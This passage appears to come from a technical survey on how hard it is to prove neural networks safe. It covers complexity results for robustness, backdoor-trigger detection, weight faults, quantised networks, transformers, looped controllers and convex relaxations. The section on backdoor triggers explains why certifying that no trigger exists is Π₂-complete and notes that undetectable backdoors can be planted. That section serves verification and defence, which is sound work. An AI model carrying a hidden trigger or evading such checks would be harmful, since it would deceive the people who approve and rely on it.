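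Every weight and constant then receives an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. There are at most 14m + 4 weights and constants. Even if every error pushed the output in the same direction, the average total shift would be at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.0167m. Because the errors are independent, their total size is rarely far from its average, so the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the smallest case in the proof, this is about 0.0003. The margin has to grow with m because the total error does.

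Suppose an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every network. A program could then solve any NP problem by translating it into one of these formulas, building the network, adding noise and running the verifier with a time limit. Its answer would be right with probability above 2/3. NP would then be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised programs can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most theorists consider this very unlikely.

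Soltanalian's theorem concerns the time needed to find an answer. The same construction also suggests a limit on certificates, though the theorem does not establish one. The argument for this limit uses the complexity class AM (Arthur–Merlin). In an AM protocol, a checker publishes random bits and a prover with unlimited computing power replies with a message. The checker must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover sends a suitable message, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover sends.

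Suppose that, for every network with safe noisy versions, at least three quarters of those versions had certificates of polynomial size. The checker could then draw the noise at random and ask the prover for a certificate that the noisy network is safe. If every assignment violates a tenth of the clauses, the noisy network is almost certainly safe, and the prover can usually supply a certificate. If the formula is satisfiable, the noisy network is almost certainly unsafe, in which case no certificate exists. This protocol would place coNP inside AM. Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025) note in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* that AM equals NP under certain assumptions about circuit size. Under those assumptions, short certificates for most of the noisy networks would imply NP = coNP.

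The noise leaves much of the network's structure in place. It affects only existing connections, so each unit still has at most three inputs, and the original network still encodes a formula. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

### Random networks and pseudorandom generators

Even if NP ≠ coNP, safe networks without short certificates could be extremely rare. To show that most members of a family are hard, theorists use a stronger conjecture about pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a circuit G that turns a random seed of n bits into a longer string of m bits that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string.

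For any string r of m bits, we can write a formula expressing that G outputs r. It has a variable for each seed bit and each gate, clauses that force each gate's variable to take the correct value, and a one-literal clause for each bit of r. Sälzer and Lange's construction then turns the formula into a network with one hidden layer that is unsafe exactly when some seed makes G output r. Changing one bit of r changes only one literal in the formula, so the networks for different strings are almost identical.

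Most of these networks are safe because G has at most 2^n outputs, while there are 2^m strings. If m = n + 100, a random string gives an unsafe network with probability at most 2^(−100).

Whether the safe networks have short certificates depends on the generator. For example, let G map the bits a and b to a, b and a third bit that is 1 when a and b differ. Its outputs are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Every output has an even number of ones, which gives a short proof that 111 is not an output. The same proof works for the other three strings that G never outputs. A good generator has no pattern like this that a short proof could use.

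Steven Rudich made this idea precise in 1997 with demi-bits generators. A nondeterministic test breaks a generator G if it accepts a noticeable share of all strings but none of G's outputs. A demi-bits generator is one that no small test can break. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) states Rudich's conjecture as the claim that, for some ε > 0, polynomial-size circuits can compute a generator that adds one bit to its seed and that no such test of size up to 2^(n^ε) can break.

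Suppose some proof system has short certificates for even 1% of the networks in this family. Given a string r, a nondeterministic test can guess a certificate for r's network and check it. The test accepts at least 1% of all strings. It never accepts an output of G, because the network for an output is unsafe and the checker is sound. The test therefore breaks the generator. Under Rudich's conjecture, then, every proof system lacks short certificates for nearly all the networks in the family once n is large enough.

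One extra bit guarantees only that at least half of the networks are safe. But Ren and colleagues report that Tzameret and Zhang showed how to extend any demi-bits generator to one with n^c extra bits, where n is the seed length and c is any constant below 1. With a seed of 10,000 bits and c = ½, this gives 100 extra bits, so a random member of the family is almost certainly safe and almost certainly has no short certificate.

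Ren and colleagues went further and constructed, for each proof system, a generator for which the system has no short proof that any given string is outside the generator's range. The system therefore has no short safety proof for any safe network in the resulting family. Their construction applies a hash function to the output of a demi-bits generator, which must stretch its seed much further, for example from n to 10n bits. According to *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property*, Ilango used Rudich's original conjecture to obtain a single generator that is hard for all proof systems. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) examines how simple such generators can be, including whether each output bit could depend on only a constant number of seed bits.

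Rudich's conjecture implies NP ≠ coNP, so it is at least as strong an assumption. Rudich proposed a candidate generator that adds up selected numbers from a list, and Ren and colleagues discuss other candidates, including one by Oded Goldreich. The algorithms that refuted ETH do not refute Rudich's conjecture, because they take more than 2^(n^ε) steps for every ε below 1.

### Whether training avoids the hard cases

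Training might not produce networks like these, and some theory supports this. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes functions, derived from Goldreich's generator, that small networks with one hidden layer can compute. Under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time program can learn these functions from examples, so ordinary training would not find them. However, a person who supplies a network can set its weights directly, and a network trained for another task may be hard to certify for a different reason.

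The reply succeeds only if trained networks share some property that makes short proofs possible. Having one hidden layer is not enough, nor is having four units per layer or a safety margin that survives noise.

It would be enough for few units to switch between active and inactive within the input region. If only 20 units switch, at most 2^20 patterns remain, or about a million, even if the network has thousands of units. In the cut network, by contrast, all boundaries pass through the points where the inputs are equal, so every unit switches inside any ball around such a point, however small. An image from a test set will usually lie on no boundary, so a small enough box around it lies within a single piece, and one list of multipliers certifies the whole box. As the box grows, it crosses more boundaries, so the difficulty depends on the network and on how large a region the safety property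 has to cover. Developers can also train networks to have few switching units.

Trained networks might also be safe for a reason that we can write down. A typical network in the generator family is safe only because G misses most strings, and there may be no simpler explanation. If training has made a network safe, a description of the mechanism it learned could be the outline of a proof. The mechanism would need to have a short description and work for every input in the region, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

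The collision avoidance networks give this reply some support. An average proof from Isac and colleagues has about 13,000 leaves, far fewer than the 10^38 pieces that the general bound allows. However, these networks are all the same size, so the results cannot show how proof length would grow in larger ones.

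## Safety properties that are harder to certify than robustness

Every safety property so far has required that, for every input in a region, the output of one fixed network stays in a permitted set. People who approve networks for use also ask questions such as whether a supplier has hidden a backdoor in the network, or whether the network stays safe if a fault changes some of its stored weights. In September 2026, Wurm formalised eight properties of this kind and placed as many as he could in complexity classes.

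### How quantifiers set the difficulty

A ReLU network can be written as a logical formula that contains only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers, and comparisons. Each unit contributes the condition that it is either active or inactive and has the matching output. The formula's length is proportional to the size of the network. We state a property of the network by putting quantifiers ("for all" and "there is") in front of the formula.

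Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding such statements with k alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all" quantifiers is complete for the k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class is Σ_k if the first block is "there is" and Π_k if it is "for all", so Σ₁ is NP and Π₁ is coNP. Robustness needs only "for all", and Wurm points out that the usual proof that it is in coNP, which uses activation patterns, is the simplest case of Sontag's theorem.

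The theorem puts an upper limit on how hard each property is to certify, but no lower limit, because formulas that come from networks might be simpler than others. Each property needs its own proof of hardness, and Wurm gives one for only some of the eight.

### Properties that compare two inputs

Non-interference means that a network's output never depends on secret inputs. For all inputs x and x′ that agree on the public values, the outputs must be equal. Two "for all"s in a row count as one block, so the property is in coNP, and Wurm shows that it is coNP-complete. Monotonicity and counterfactual fairness are also coNP-complete. Monotonicity, which regulators require of some credit and insurance models, means that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Counterfactual fairness means that changing a protected attribute never changes the class. As with robustness, short certificates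 for these properties exist in every case only if NP = coNP. Existing verifiers can check these properties by running two copies of the network side by side.

Exact non-interference is rarely a useful requirement, because a trained network usually violates it by a negligible amount. A version with a tolerance requires that for every input in one group, some input in a second group has nearly the same output. This adds an existential quantifier, which moves the property up to Π₂. Wurm conjectures that the property is Π₂-complete.

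Inversion is an attack that reconstructs an input from the network's output. Wurm's decision problem, which is coNP-complete, is to determine whether all permitted inputs with outputs in a given set lie within a distance δ of one another. If they do, the output reveals the input to within δ. The opposite claim, that the network resists inversion, has a short proof consisting of two permitted inputs more than δ apart whose outputs are both in the set. Such a pair is weak reassurance, because the attacker may still be able to narrow the input down to two small regions. Wurm's hardness proof also relies on sets of outputs that the network may be unable to produce, so the problem might be easier for outputs that occur.

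### Backdoor triggers

A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input carries a trigger. In the standard example, the trigger is a small patch of fixed pixel values that makes the network output a particular class whatever the rest of the image contains. Wurm asks whether there is a patch, with values from a finite list, such that the network assigns the target class to every input carrying it. This "there is … for all" question is Σ₂-complete.

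The hardness proof starts from a formula with two groups of variables, u and v. The question is whether some choice of u values leaves the formula unsatisfied for every choice of v values. Wurm builds a network with one input per variable and an output M that counts the satisfied clauses when every input is 0 or 1. At any other input, M is no larger than at the nearest input made up of 0s and 1s. A second output is always m − ½, where m is the number of clauses, and the network chooses the target class when M is below that value. The patch covers the u inputs and can set each one only to 0 or 1.

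If some u values make the formula unsatisfiable, every choice of v leaves at least one clause false. M is then at most m − 1, so the patch with those u values forces the target class on every input. Conversely, if a patch always forces the target class, M never reaches m, so no v values satisfy every clause. For example, suppose the clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", for which the constant output is 1.5. The patch u = 0 leaves one clause false whichever value v takes, so M is at most 1 and the patch is a trigger. The patch u = 1 satisfies both clauses, so M is 2 and the patch is not a trigger.

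Buyers usually want a certificate that no trigger exists, meaning that for every patch, some input carries the patch but is not assigned to the target class. This claim is Π₂-complete because it negates the Σ₂-complete claim that a trigger exists. One input can rule out one patch, but a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 grey values has about 4.7 × 10^21 possibilities. As with robustness, every trigger-free network would have a polynomial-size certificate only if NP = coNP. The condition is no stricter here because NP = coNP would make every level of the polynomial hierarchy equal to NP.

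Wurm shows that even a polynomial number of calls to a perfect robustness verifier would not be enough to decide whether a trigger exists, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level. Similarly, if a checker that could call such a verifier needed only short certificates to confirm that no trigger exists, Π₂ would lie inside Σ₂ and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

Some networks nevertheless have an easy certificate. If one image stays outside the target class under every possible patch, then no patch works on all images, and proving this about one image is an ordinary robustness problem. But the definition is strict, since a patch that works on all images except one does not count as a trigger. A procedure by Pham and Sun, which Wurm cites, instead aims to certify that no patch of a given shape reaches a given success rate.

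The restriction of patch values to a finite list also matters. If they can be any real number, setting u to ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as false in Wurm's network, so ½ works as a trigger for the clause "u or not u" although neither 0 nor 1 does. Wurm suggests that this may be why detection methods that search over continuous values often find "triggers" that nobody planted, but he has not tested the explanation. Whether the continuous problem is Σ₂-hard is open. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also plant backdoors that no efficient method detects.

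### Faults in the weights

Radiation, deliberate attacks on memory and the imprecision of analogue chips can all change a network's weights. A safety property that allows for such faults requires the output to stay in the permitted set for every input and every combination of weights within stated tolerances. Sontag's theorem does not place this property in coNP, even though it contains only "for all", because each unit now multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value and the theorem does not cover formulas with products of unknowns.

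With fixed weights, every unsafe network has a counterexample of manageable length. This can fail when the weights may vary. Suppose the input is always 1 and two successive layers use the same weight w, which may lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The value after the second layer is w². Two more ReLU units can compute |w² − 2|, and the safety property is that this output stays above 0. The only counterexample is w = √2, which has infinitely many digits.

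Wurm proves that safety under weight faults is complete for the universal theory of the reals (∀ℝ), the class of problems that translate into statements of the form "for all real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold". His proof encodes equations such as a + b = c and ab = 1 over unknowns between ½ and 2, and the network computes the products by using one weight in two places. The problem stays this hard even if the tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights, so more precise manufacturing does not remove the difficulty. The ReLU units are not the main cause either, because in networks that only add and multiply by weights, finding a fault that leads to a forbidden output is complete for ∃ℝ, the corresponding "there exist" class. When the weights are fixed, all the standard verification problems for such networks can be solved in polynomial time.

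Because coNP lies inside ∀ℝ, polynomial certificates of safety under weight faults would imply NP = coNP. The converse may fail, because NP = coNP would give short certificates to every property in the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody knows whether ∀ℝ lies inside the hierarchy. Wurm describes the problem as lying outside it, and most specialists would agree, but this is unproven. ∀ℝ is contained in PSPACE, and if PSPACE equals P, which nobody has ruled out, then ∀ℝ lies inside the hierarchy.

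This result matters most for analogue hardware, where all the weights drift slightly at the same time. In digital memory, a faulty weight has one of finitely many values, so a counterexample can list the faulty weights exactly, together with an activation pattern. That puts the problem back in coNP. Wurm leaves open the case in which the network uses each weight only once, and the case in which a single weight is faulty.

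### Limited precision

Engineers often quantise the networks they deploy, storing the weights in only a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger et al., 2020) proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs. The paper concludes that quantised networks are harder to verify than networks with real arithmetic.

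Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that quantisation does not cause the jump to PSPACE. For a fixed precision, finding a counterexample is NP-complete whether the property consists of linear inequalities or bit-vector formulas. They attribute the jump to the richer language for properties. The PSPACE-hard version also specifies the arithmetic separately from the network. A few characters are enough to specify million-bit arithmetic, but an input to such a network can take a million bits to write down, so even a counterexample may be very long.

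For a network on ordinary 8-bit or 32-bit hardware, a counterexample is an input, and the checker runs the network on it. Safety is therefore in coNP, as it is for exact arithmetic, and the claim covers the function that the hardware computes, including its rounding.

PSPACE-hard properties are less likely to have short certificates than properties in coNP. If a PSPACE-hard property had polynomial-size certificates that could be checked in polynomial time, PSPACE would equal NP. A more powerful checker would not help much. According to *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems*, short solutions would put all of PSPACE inside the polynomial hierarchy even if checking them were a problem at some level of that hierarchy.

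### Transformers and inputs of any length

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols of varying length, and at each position it combines information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole sequence and then accepts or rejects it, accepts any sequence at all. Many safety properties take the opposite form, for example that a filter never accepts a message in which a key lacks its required value.

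The answer depends mainly on what limits the length of the sequence and the precision of the arithmetic:

| Setting | Does the encoder accept some sequence? | Polynomial certificates that it accepts none |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | undecidable | impossible |
| Any length, precision grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | impossible |
| Length at most n, with n counted as part of the problem's size | NP-complete | only if NP = coNP |
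| Length at most n, with n written in digits | NEXP-complete | impossible |
| Fixed precision, position codes that repeat | in NEXP | not settled by this result |
| Fixed precision, any position codes | decidable, NEXP-hard | impossible |

In the rows marked "impossible", some encoders accept nothing but have no polynomial certificate of this, and the proof needs no unproved assumption. For the NEXP rows, the proof uses the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, which implies that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP. Deciding whether an encoder accepts any input is NEXP-hard, so deciding whether it accepts nothing is coNEXP-hard. If every encoder that accepts nothing had a polynomial certificate of this, coNEXP would lie inside NP. Since coNP lies inside coNEXP, NP and coNP would then be equal. Taking complements would also put NEXP inside coNP, and therefore inside NP, which contradicts the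 theorem.

Refining the argument shows that, for some constant c > 0 and infinitely many sizes n, some of these certificates need at least 2^(n^c) symbols. In the NEXP-complete case, even exponential length may not be enough, because certificates of that length always exist only if NEXP = coNEXP, which is another open problem.

Fixed precision can lead to even harder problems. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer, as they define it, accepts at least one sequence is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. This class is provably larger than NP. The difficulty arises because some transformers of polynomial size recognise patterns for which the smallest finite automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time, is doubly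 exponential in size.

Deployed models limit the length of their input. If a model reads at most a million symbols, a counterexample has at most a million symbols, and a checker can run the model on it. Safety is then in coNP, if we measure the size of certificates against the length limit as well as the number of weights. The unconditional results apply when a short description of the model must cover sequences that are exponentially long or of any length.

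### Networks in a loop

A network that controls a vehicle or machine runs repeatedly, and each decision affects its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, November 2026) studies a simple version in which a ReLU network's output becomes its next input. The state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1, and no layer has more than four units. The question is whether some permitted starting state leads to a forbidden state within T steps.

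Their proof makes the loop simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The first number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and the second stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state. The symbols are the base-4 digits 1 and 3, as in the one-input construction. The third number is working space. The fourth starts at 0, rises if the machine is about to read an invalid digit, and never falls. Forbidden states must have 0 as their fourth number, so a starting point that leads the machine to read an invalid digit cannot produce a false counterexample.

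The difficulty depends on how we state the time limit T. If T counts towards the size of the problem, we can unroll the loop into T copies of the network, and deciding safety is coNP-complete. An hour of a controller that acts ten times a second unrolls into 36,000 copies. If T is written in digits, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of digits. Deciding whether the loop can reach a forbidden state is then NEXP-complete, and some safe loops provably have no polynomial certificate. With no time limit, safety is undecidable.

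Undecidability also means that, for any fixed sound theory with checkable proofs, some safe looped networks have no proof of safety. Otherwise, a program could decide safety by searching for a counterexample and a proof at the same time, since one of the searches would always succeed. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives an explicit example. A looped network can simulate a machine that lists the theorems of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and halts if it finds a contradiction, and can reach a forbidden state exactly when the machine halts. If set theory is consistent, the network is safe, but set theory cannot prove this. A stronger theory that assumes set theory is consistent can prove it. Even for the looped networks that set theory can prove safe, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the shortest proof.

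Many loops still have short certificates. If a region contains every starting state and no forbidden state, and one pass through the network maps the region into itself, the loop stays safe forever. The certificate only has to prove a claim about a single pass. Simulating the machine also requires numbers of unlimited precision, whereas a double-precision number holds only about 26 base-4 digits. A loop with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, so its safety is decidable, although even four 32-bit numbers have 2^128 possible states. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to become easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states, because their construction multiplies distances by 4 whenever the tape moves.

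### Claims that safety is unprovable in principle

In April 2026, Hasan argued for a much broader limit, which would apply to advanced AI systems in general. Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* claims that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Here x encodes one finite interaction, made up of an input, the system's output and a policy the output should obey.

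Hasan proves that, for a given sound theory and all large enough n, the theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x is compliant and K(x) > n", where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs for such a statement and print the x it mentions. For example, if the search routine takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program needs only a few extra bits to store n, so it prints x with far fewer than 20,000 bits. This contradicts the statement it found, which must be true because the theory is sound.

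This is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem with the words "x is compliant" added. The unprovable part is K(x) > n, and the argument works equally well with any property that every string has in place of compliance. It therefore doesn't show that compliance itself is unprovable. If the policy is "the chosen speed is at most 50", a program can read the speed and compare it with 50, however complex the input camera image is. Compliance can be easy to prove for whole networks too. If the last layer computes 1 − max(0, 1 − z), the output never exceeds 1, and the proof takes one line even if the earlier layers contain a billion random weights. Hasan's proposed remedy, attaching a proof to each interaction, also requires compliance to be provable in some fixed system that can check those proofs.

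Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe machine learning. The one most closely related to proof size assumes that a system can represent every true-or-false function of m input bits, and that a verifier must detect any error rate above a tolerance smaller than 2^(−m). Verification is then coNP-complete, because a single bad input among 2^m can make the system unsafe. Yao places a tolerance of one in a billion inside this hard range for sufficiently complex systems. But 2^(−m) shrinks as m grows, so a tolerance of one in a billion is in the range only when the input has 29 bits or fewer. There are then at most about 540 million inputs, which a computer can test one by one.

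Yao also claims that the set of weights that give a robustly safe network has measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would almost never be safe. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, assumes that its gradient is usually not zero, and argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always reduce the margin below the required level. This is false when the margin is larger than required, because a small enough change to the weights changes a continuous margin only slightly. Consider a system with one input x between 0 and 1 and one adjustable constant b, which is unsafe when x + b ≥ 2. The unsafe inputs begin at 2 − b, so for every b up to 0.9 they stay at least 0.1 away from the permitted range. These safe constants fill a half-line, which does not have measure zero. To prove a further theorem, that training almost never reaches a safe network,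 Yao assumes as an axiom that the safe set is extremely thin.

Rice's theorem is a more serious obstacle, but its scope is limited. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Similar limits apply to a looped network with unlimited time and precision, or to an AI agent that can write and run any program without limits on time or memory. They do not apply to a single pass through a network on a bounded region, or to a loop with a step limit, because a finite search always gives an answer in those cases. The theorem also does not rule out a proof for a particular program, so a developer can design a system together with its proof of safety without having to decide the question for arbitrary programs.

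## Short certificates from convex relaxations

A proof system can keep all its certificates short if it is allowed to leave some safe networks without one. Most fast verifiers are incomplete in this way. They replace the network with a convex relaxation, a larger set of behaviours that contains all the real ones and is easy to optimise over. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce that output.

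### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU unit with sum z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then y = z, and if u ≤ 0, then y = 0, so neither case needs a relaxation. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph of y is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation fills in the triangle between these three points:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

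No smaller convex set contains the bent line. With l = −1 and u = 1, the last condition is y ≤ (z + 1)/2, so at z = 0 the relaxed output can be anything from 0 to ½, although the actual output is 0.

Relaxing every unit in this way turns the network into a linear program. In the two-unit network y = 2b − a, only b can switch between active and inactive on the square, so a = 2x₁ + x₂. The input to b, x₂ − x₁, lies between −1 and 1, which gives b ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Substituting both into y gives y ≤ 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 for the bound on b and 3 for x₁ ≥ 0, together with the equations for a and y. It covers the whole square without dividing it into pieces.

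Gokavarapu proves that such a list of rational multipliers exists for every upper bound that follows from a linear program with rational coefficients and at least one solution. The checker works as before, except that the weighted inequalities must add up to the claimed bound, or a stronger one, instead of a contradiction. A list that rules out a counterexample still needs at most one more nonzero multiplier than there are variables. A network with 784 inputs and 1,000 ReLU units has 2,784 variables if we count a sum and an output for each unit, so 2,785 nonzero multipliers are enough.

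The values of l and u need proofs too, and each proof is another list of the same kind. With two bounds per unit, there are 2,000 more lists, and the whole certificate has fewer than 5.6 million multipliers. If we round l and u outwards to a fixed number of digits, the certificate's size stays polynomial in the size of the network. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so finding, storing and checking the certificate are all feasible, but the system is incomplete.

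### How far the bounds are from the truth

For a single edge of the cut network, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the two units are at most (z + 1)/2 and (−z + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1, which is the true maximum.

For the triangle graph, the relaxation gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. When all three inputs equal ½, every sum is 0, but the relaxation lets each of the six units output ½. It does not enforce the constraint that three numbers between 0 and 1 cannot all be at distance 1 from one another. If the graph joins every pair of 20 vertices, the relaxation gives 190, one for each edge, while the true maximum is 100, from a cut with ten vertices on each side.

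Every graph has a cut containing at least half its edges, so for these networks the bound is never more than twice the true maximum. Negative weights remove even this guarantee. The function

|x₁ − x₂| − |x₂ − x₃| − |x₁ − x₃|

is never positive, because going from x₁ to x₂ by way of x₃ cannot shorten the distance. The relaxation gives a maximum of 1, again with all inputs at ½. Multiplying the output weights by a million raises the bound to a million and leaves the true maximum at 0. No fixed factor therefore limits the relaxation's error, and unlike the earlier result for proof systems in general, this one does not depend on NP ≠ coNP.

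### Intervals and lines

Solving a linear program for every unit is slow in a large network, so many verifiers use faster methods. One of these, interval bound propagation, works through the network from input to output and stores only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value. This takes about as much work as running the network twice, and the checker can repeat it, so no separate certificate is needed.

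Interval bounds don't account for dependence between units. Each edge of the cut network has two units that lie between 0 and 1, so its interval bound is 2, even though the two units are never active together. The bound is therefore 6 for the triangle graph and 380 for the graph joining all pairs of 20 vertices. In the two-unit network, the interval bound is 2 because it allows b = 1 and a = 0 together, although no single input produces both.

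Linear bound propagation keeps more information. It bounds each unit above by the sloping edge of the triangle and below by the line αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier works backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing each unit with its upper line where its coefficient is positive and its lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. Two well-known verifiers, CROWN and DeepPoly, work this way.

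The choice of slope affects how tight the bound is. To bound the two-unit network's output from below, we replace b with α(x₂ − x₁). With α = 0, the lower bound is −2x₁ − x₂, which is at least −3, the network's true minimum. With α = 1, it is x₂ − 4x₁, which can fall to −4. A certificate needs only one slope for each unit that can switch, because the checker can recompute everything else.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fast and Complete* that these slopes correspond to multipliers in the linear program, so the best slopes give the same bound as the program if both use the same l and u. Their verifier also adjusts the slopes it uses to compute l and u, which narrows the triangles and sometimes gives a better bound than a linear program with fixed triangles. Because the method resembles an ordinary backward pass through the network, it runs well on graphics processors.

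### The convex barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that nearly all the fast verifiers of the time were special cases of one scheme, which relaxes each unit separately. For ReLU networks, no method in this scheme can give tighter bounds than the linear program with triangles, even if it uses the dual problem, as several did.

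To find out how much this limit matters in practice, they spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the linear programs exactly. One of their networks classified handwritten digits, had two hidden layers of 100 units, and had been trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool it). When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, an attack caused errors on 15.9% of the test images. The linear program certified only 38.4% of the images, whereas a complete verifier given an hour per image certified 65.6%. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust, but the linear program could not certify them.

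The scheme does not cover every convex relaxation. Semidefinite relaxations, for example, can also use the rule that a square is never negative. This rule is enough to prove the exact bound for the graph with an edge between every pair of 20 vertices. The maximum is at a corner of the cube, so let sᵢ be 1 if xᵢ = 1 and −1 if xᵢ = 0. The square of the sum of all sᵢ equals 20 plus twice the sum of the products sᵢsⱼ over all pairs. Since the square is at least 0, the products sum to at least −10. Each edge contributes (1 − sᵢsⱼ)/2 to the cut, so the total is at most (190 + 10)/2 = 100. This network therefore has a short proof of its exact maximum, and the gap between 190 and 100 comes from the rules of the proof system.

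*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a method that gets past the limit while still treating one unit at a time. The method relaxes each unit as a function of all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum z. In tests on standard networks, a fast algorithm based on this idea outperformed the best possible method within the older scheme.

A small example shows why the separate inputs help. We can compute the larger of two numbers as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, the triangle relaxation bounds the unit's output by (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the bound on the total reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. But x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, so the unit's output is also at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ gives a bound of exactly 1 on the total.

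### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have at least one network whose relaxed bounds are exact on every box of inputs.

No finite ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. The proof restricts the network to a region around a point where x₁ = x₂, small enough that every unit that still switches does so exactly on that line. There the network simplifies to a linear function plus a multiple of max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the simplification never loosens the relaxation. The only formula of this form that computes the maximum is the one with the bound of 1.5. Yet the exact bound has a one-line proof, because the maximum never falls as either input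 rises and so is largest at the top corner of the box.

The relaxations do better with a single input. For each type of piecewise linear function, the table shows whether every function of that type has a network with exact bounds. "Open" marks the cases that Baader and colleagues left unresolved.

| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
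|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| Lines (DeepPoly) | yes | yes | open |
| Triangles | yes | yes | open |
| All units of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

Intervals already fail on |x|, the function that the cut network computes for each edge. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that intervals also fail on a classification task with three points on a line. The network must be robust around each point, at any radius below the one at which neighbouring regions touch. No ReLU network has interval proofs for all these regions.

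A gap between the regions does not always make interval proofs possible. Suppose the points are 2 apart, their classes alternate, and the network must be robust within a radius α of each point, where α is at most 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no network with one hidden layer has interval proofs for 2/α + 5 or more such points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = ½, this rules out nine or more points. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify the points robustly, so the limitation here comes entirely from the proof method.

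### Relaxing many units together

Relaxing the six units of a triangle in the cut network one at a time ignores how they depend on each other and gives a bound of 3 for the triangle. Relaxing them together gives the correct value of 2. The complete graph on 20 vertices contains 1,140 triangles, and each edge belongs to 18 of them. Adding the triangle bounds and dividing by 18 therefore gives a bound of about 126.7 for the whole graph, well below the 190 from separate relaxation but still above the true maximum of 100.

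Relaxing the whole layer together would give exactly 100. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the units, and a weighted sum has the same maximum on a set as on the smallest convex set containing it. This relaxation is therefore exact for every cut network. But deciding safety for cut networks is coNP-complete, so if NP ≠ coNP, some of these exact relaxations imply bounds that have no short proof. A relaxation can therefore fail because it is too loose or because it is too complicated to certify.

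With more layers, even the best relaxation of each whole layer can be loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first layer maps a square of inputs to a small triangle with two spikes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is never below 1 on this shape. Any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. The relaxation therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0, and larger output weights make the error as large as we like.

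Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem either, unless the relaxation covers all of them. Even if a method can jointly relax 99% of a network's layers, however many there are, Mao and colleagues can insert enough layers between the two halves of the example, each passing its values on unchanged, that no group the method relaxes together contains both halves. The network still computes the same function, but the error returns. They call this limit the universal convex barrier.

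Their positive result is that every ReLU network has an equivalent one that layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. The construction adds a final part that clips the output to its true range. This does not give the original network a short certificate. A network clipped at k obviously never exceeds k, but it equals the original only if the original never exceeds k, which is the claim to be proved. A verifier can make a relaxation complete without changing the network by splitting the region into cases and relaxing each separately.

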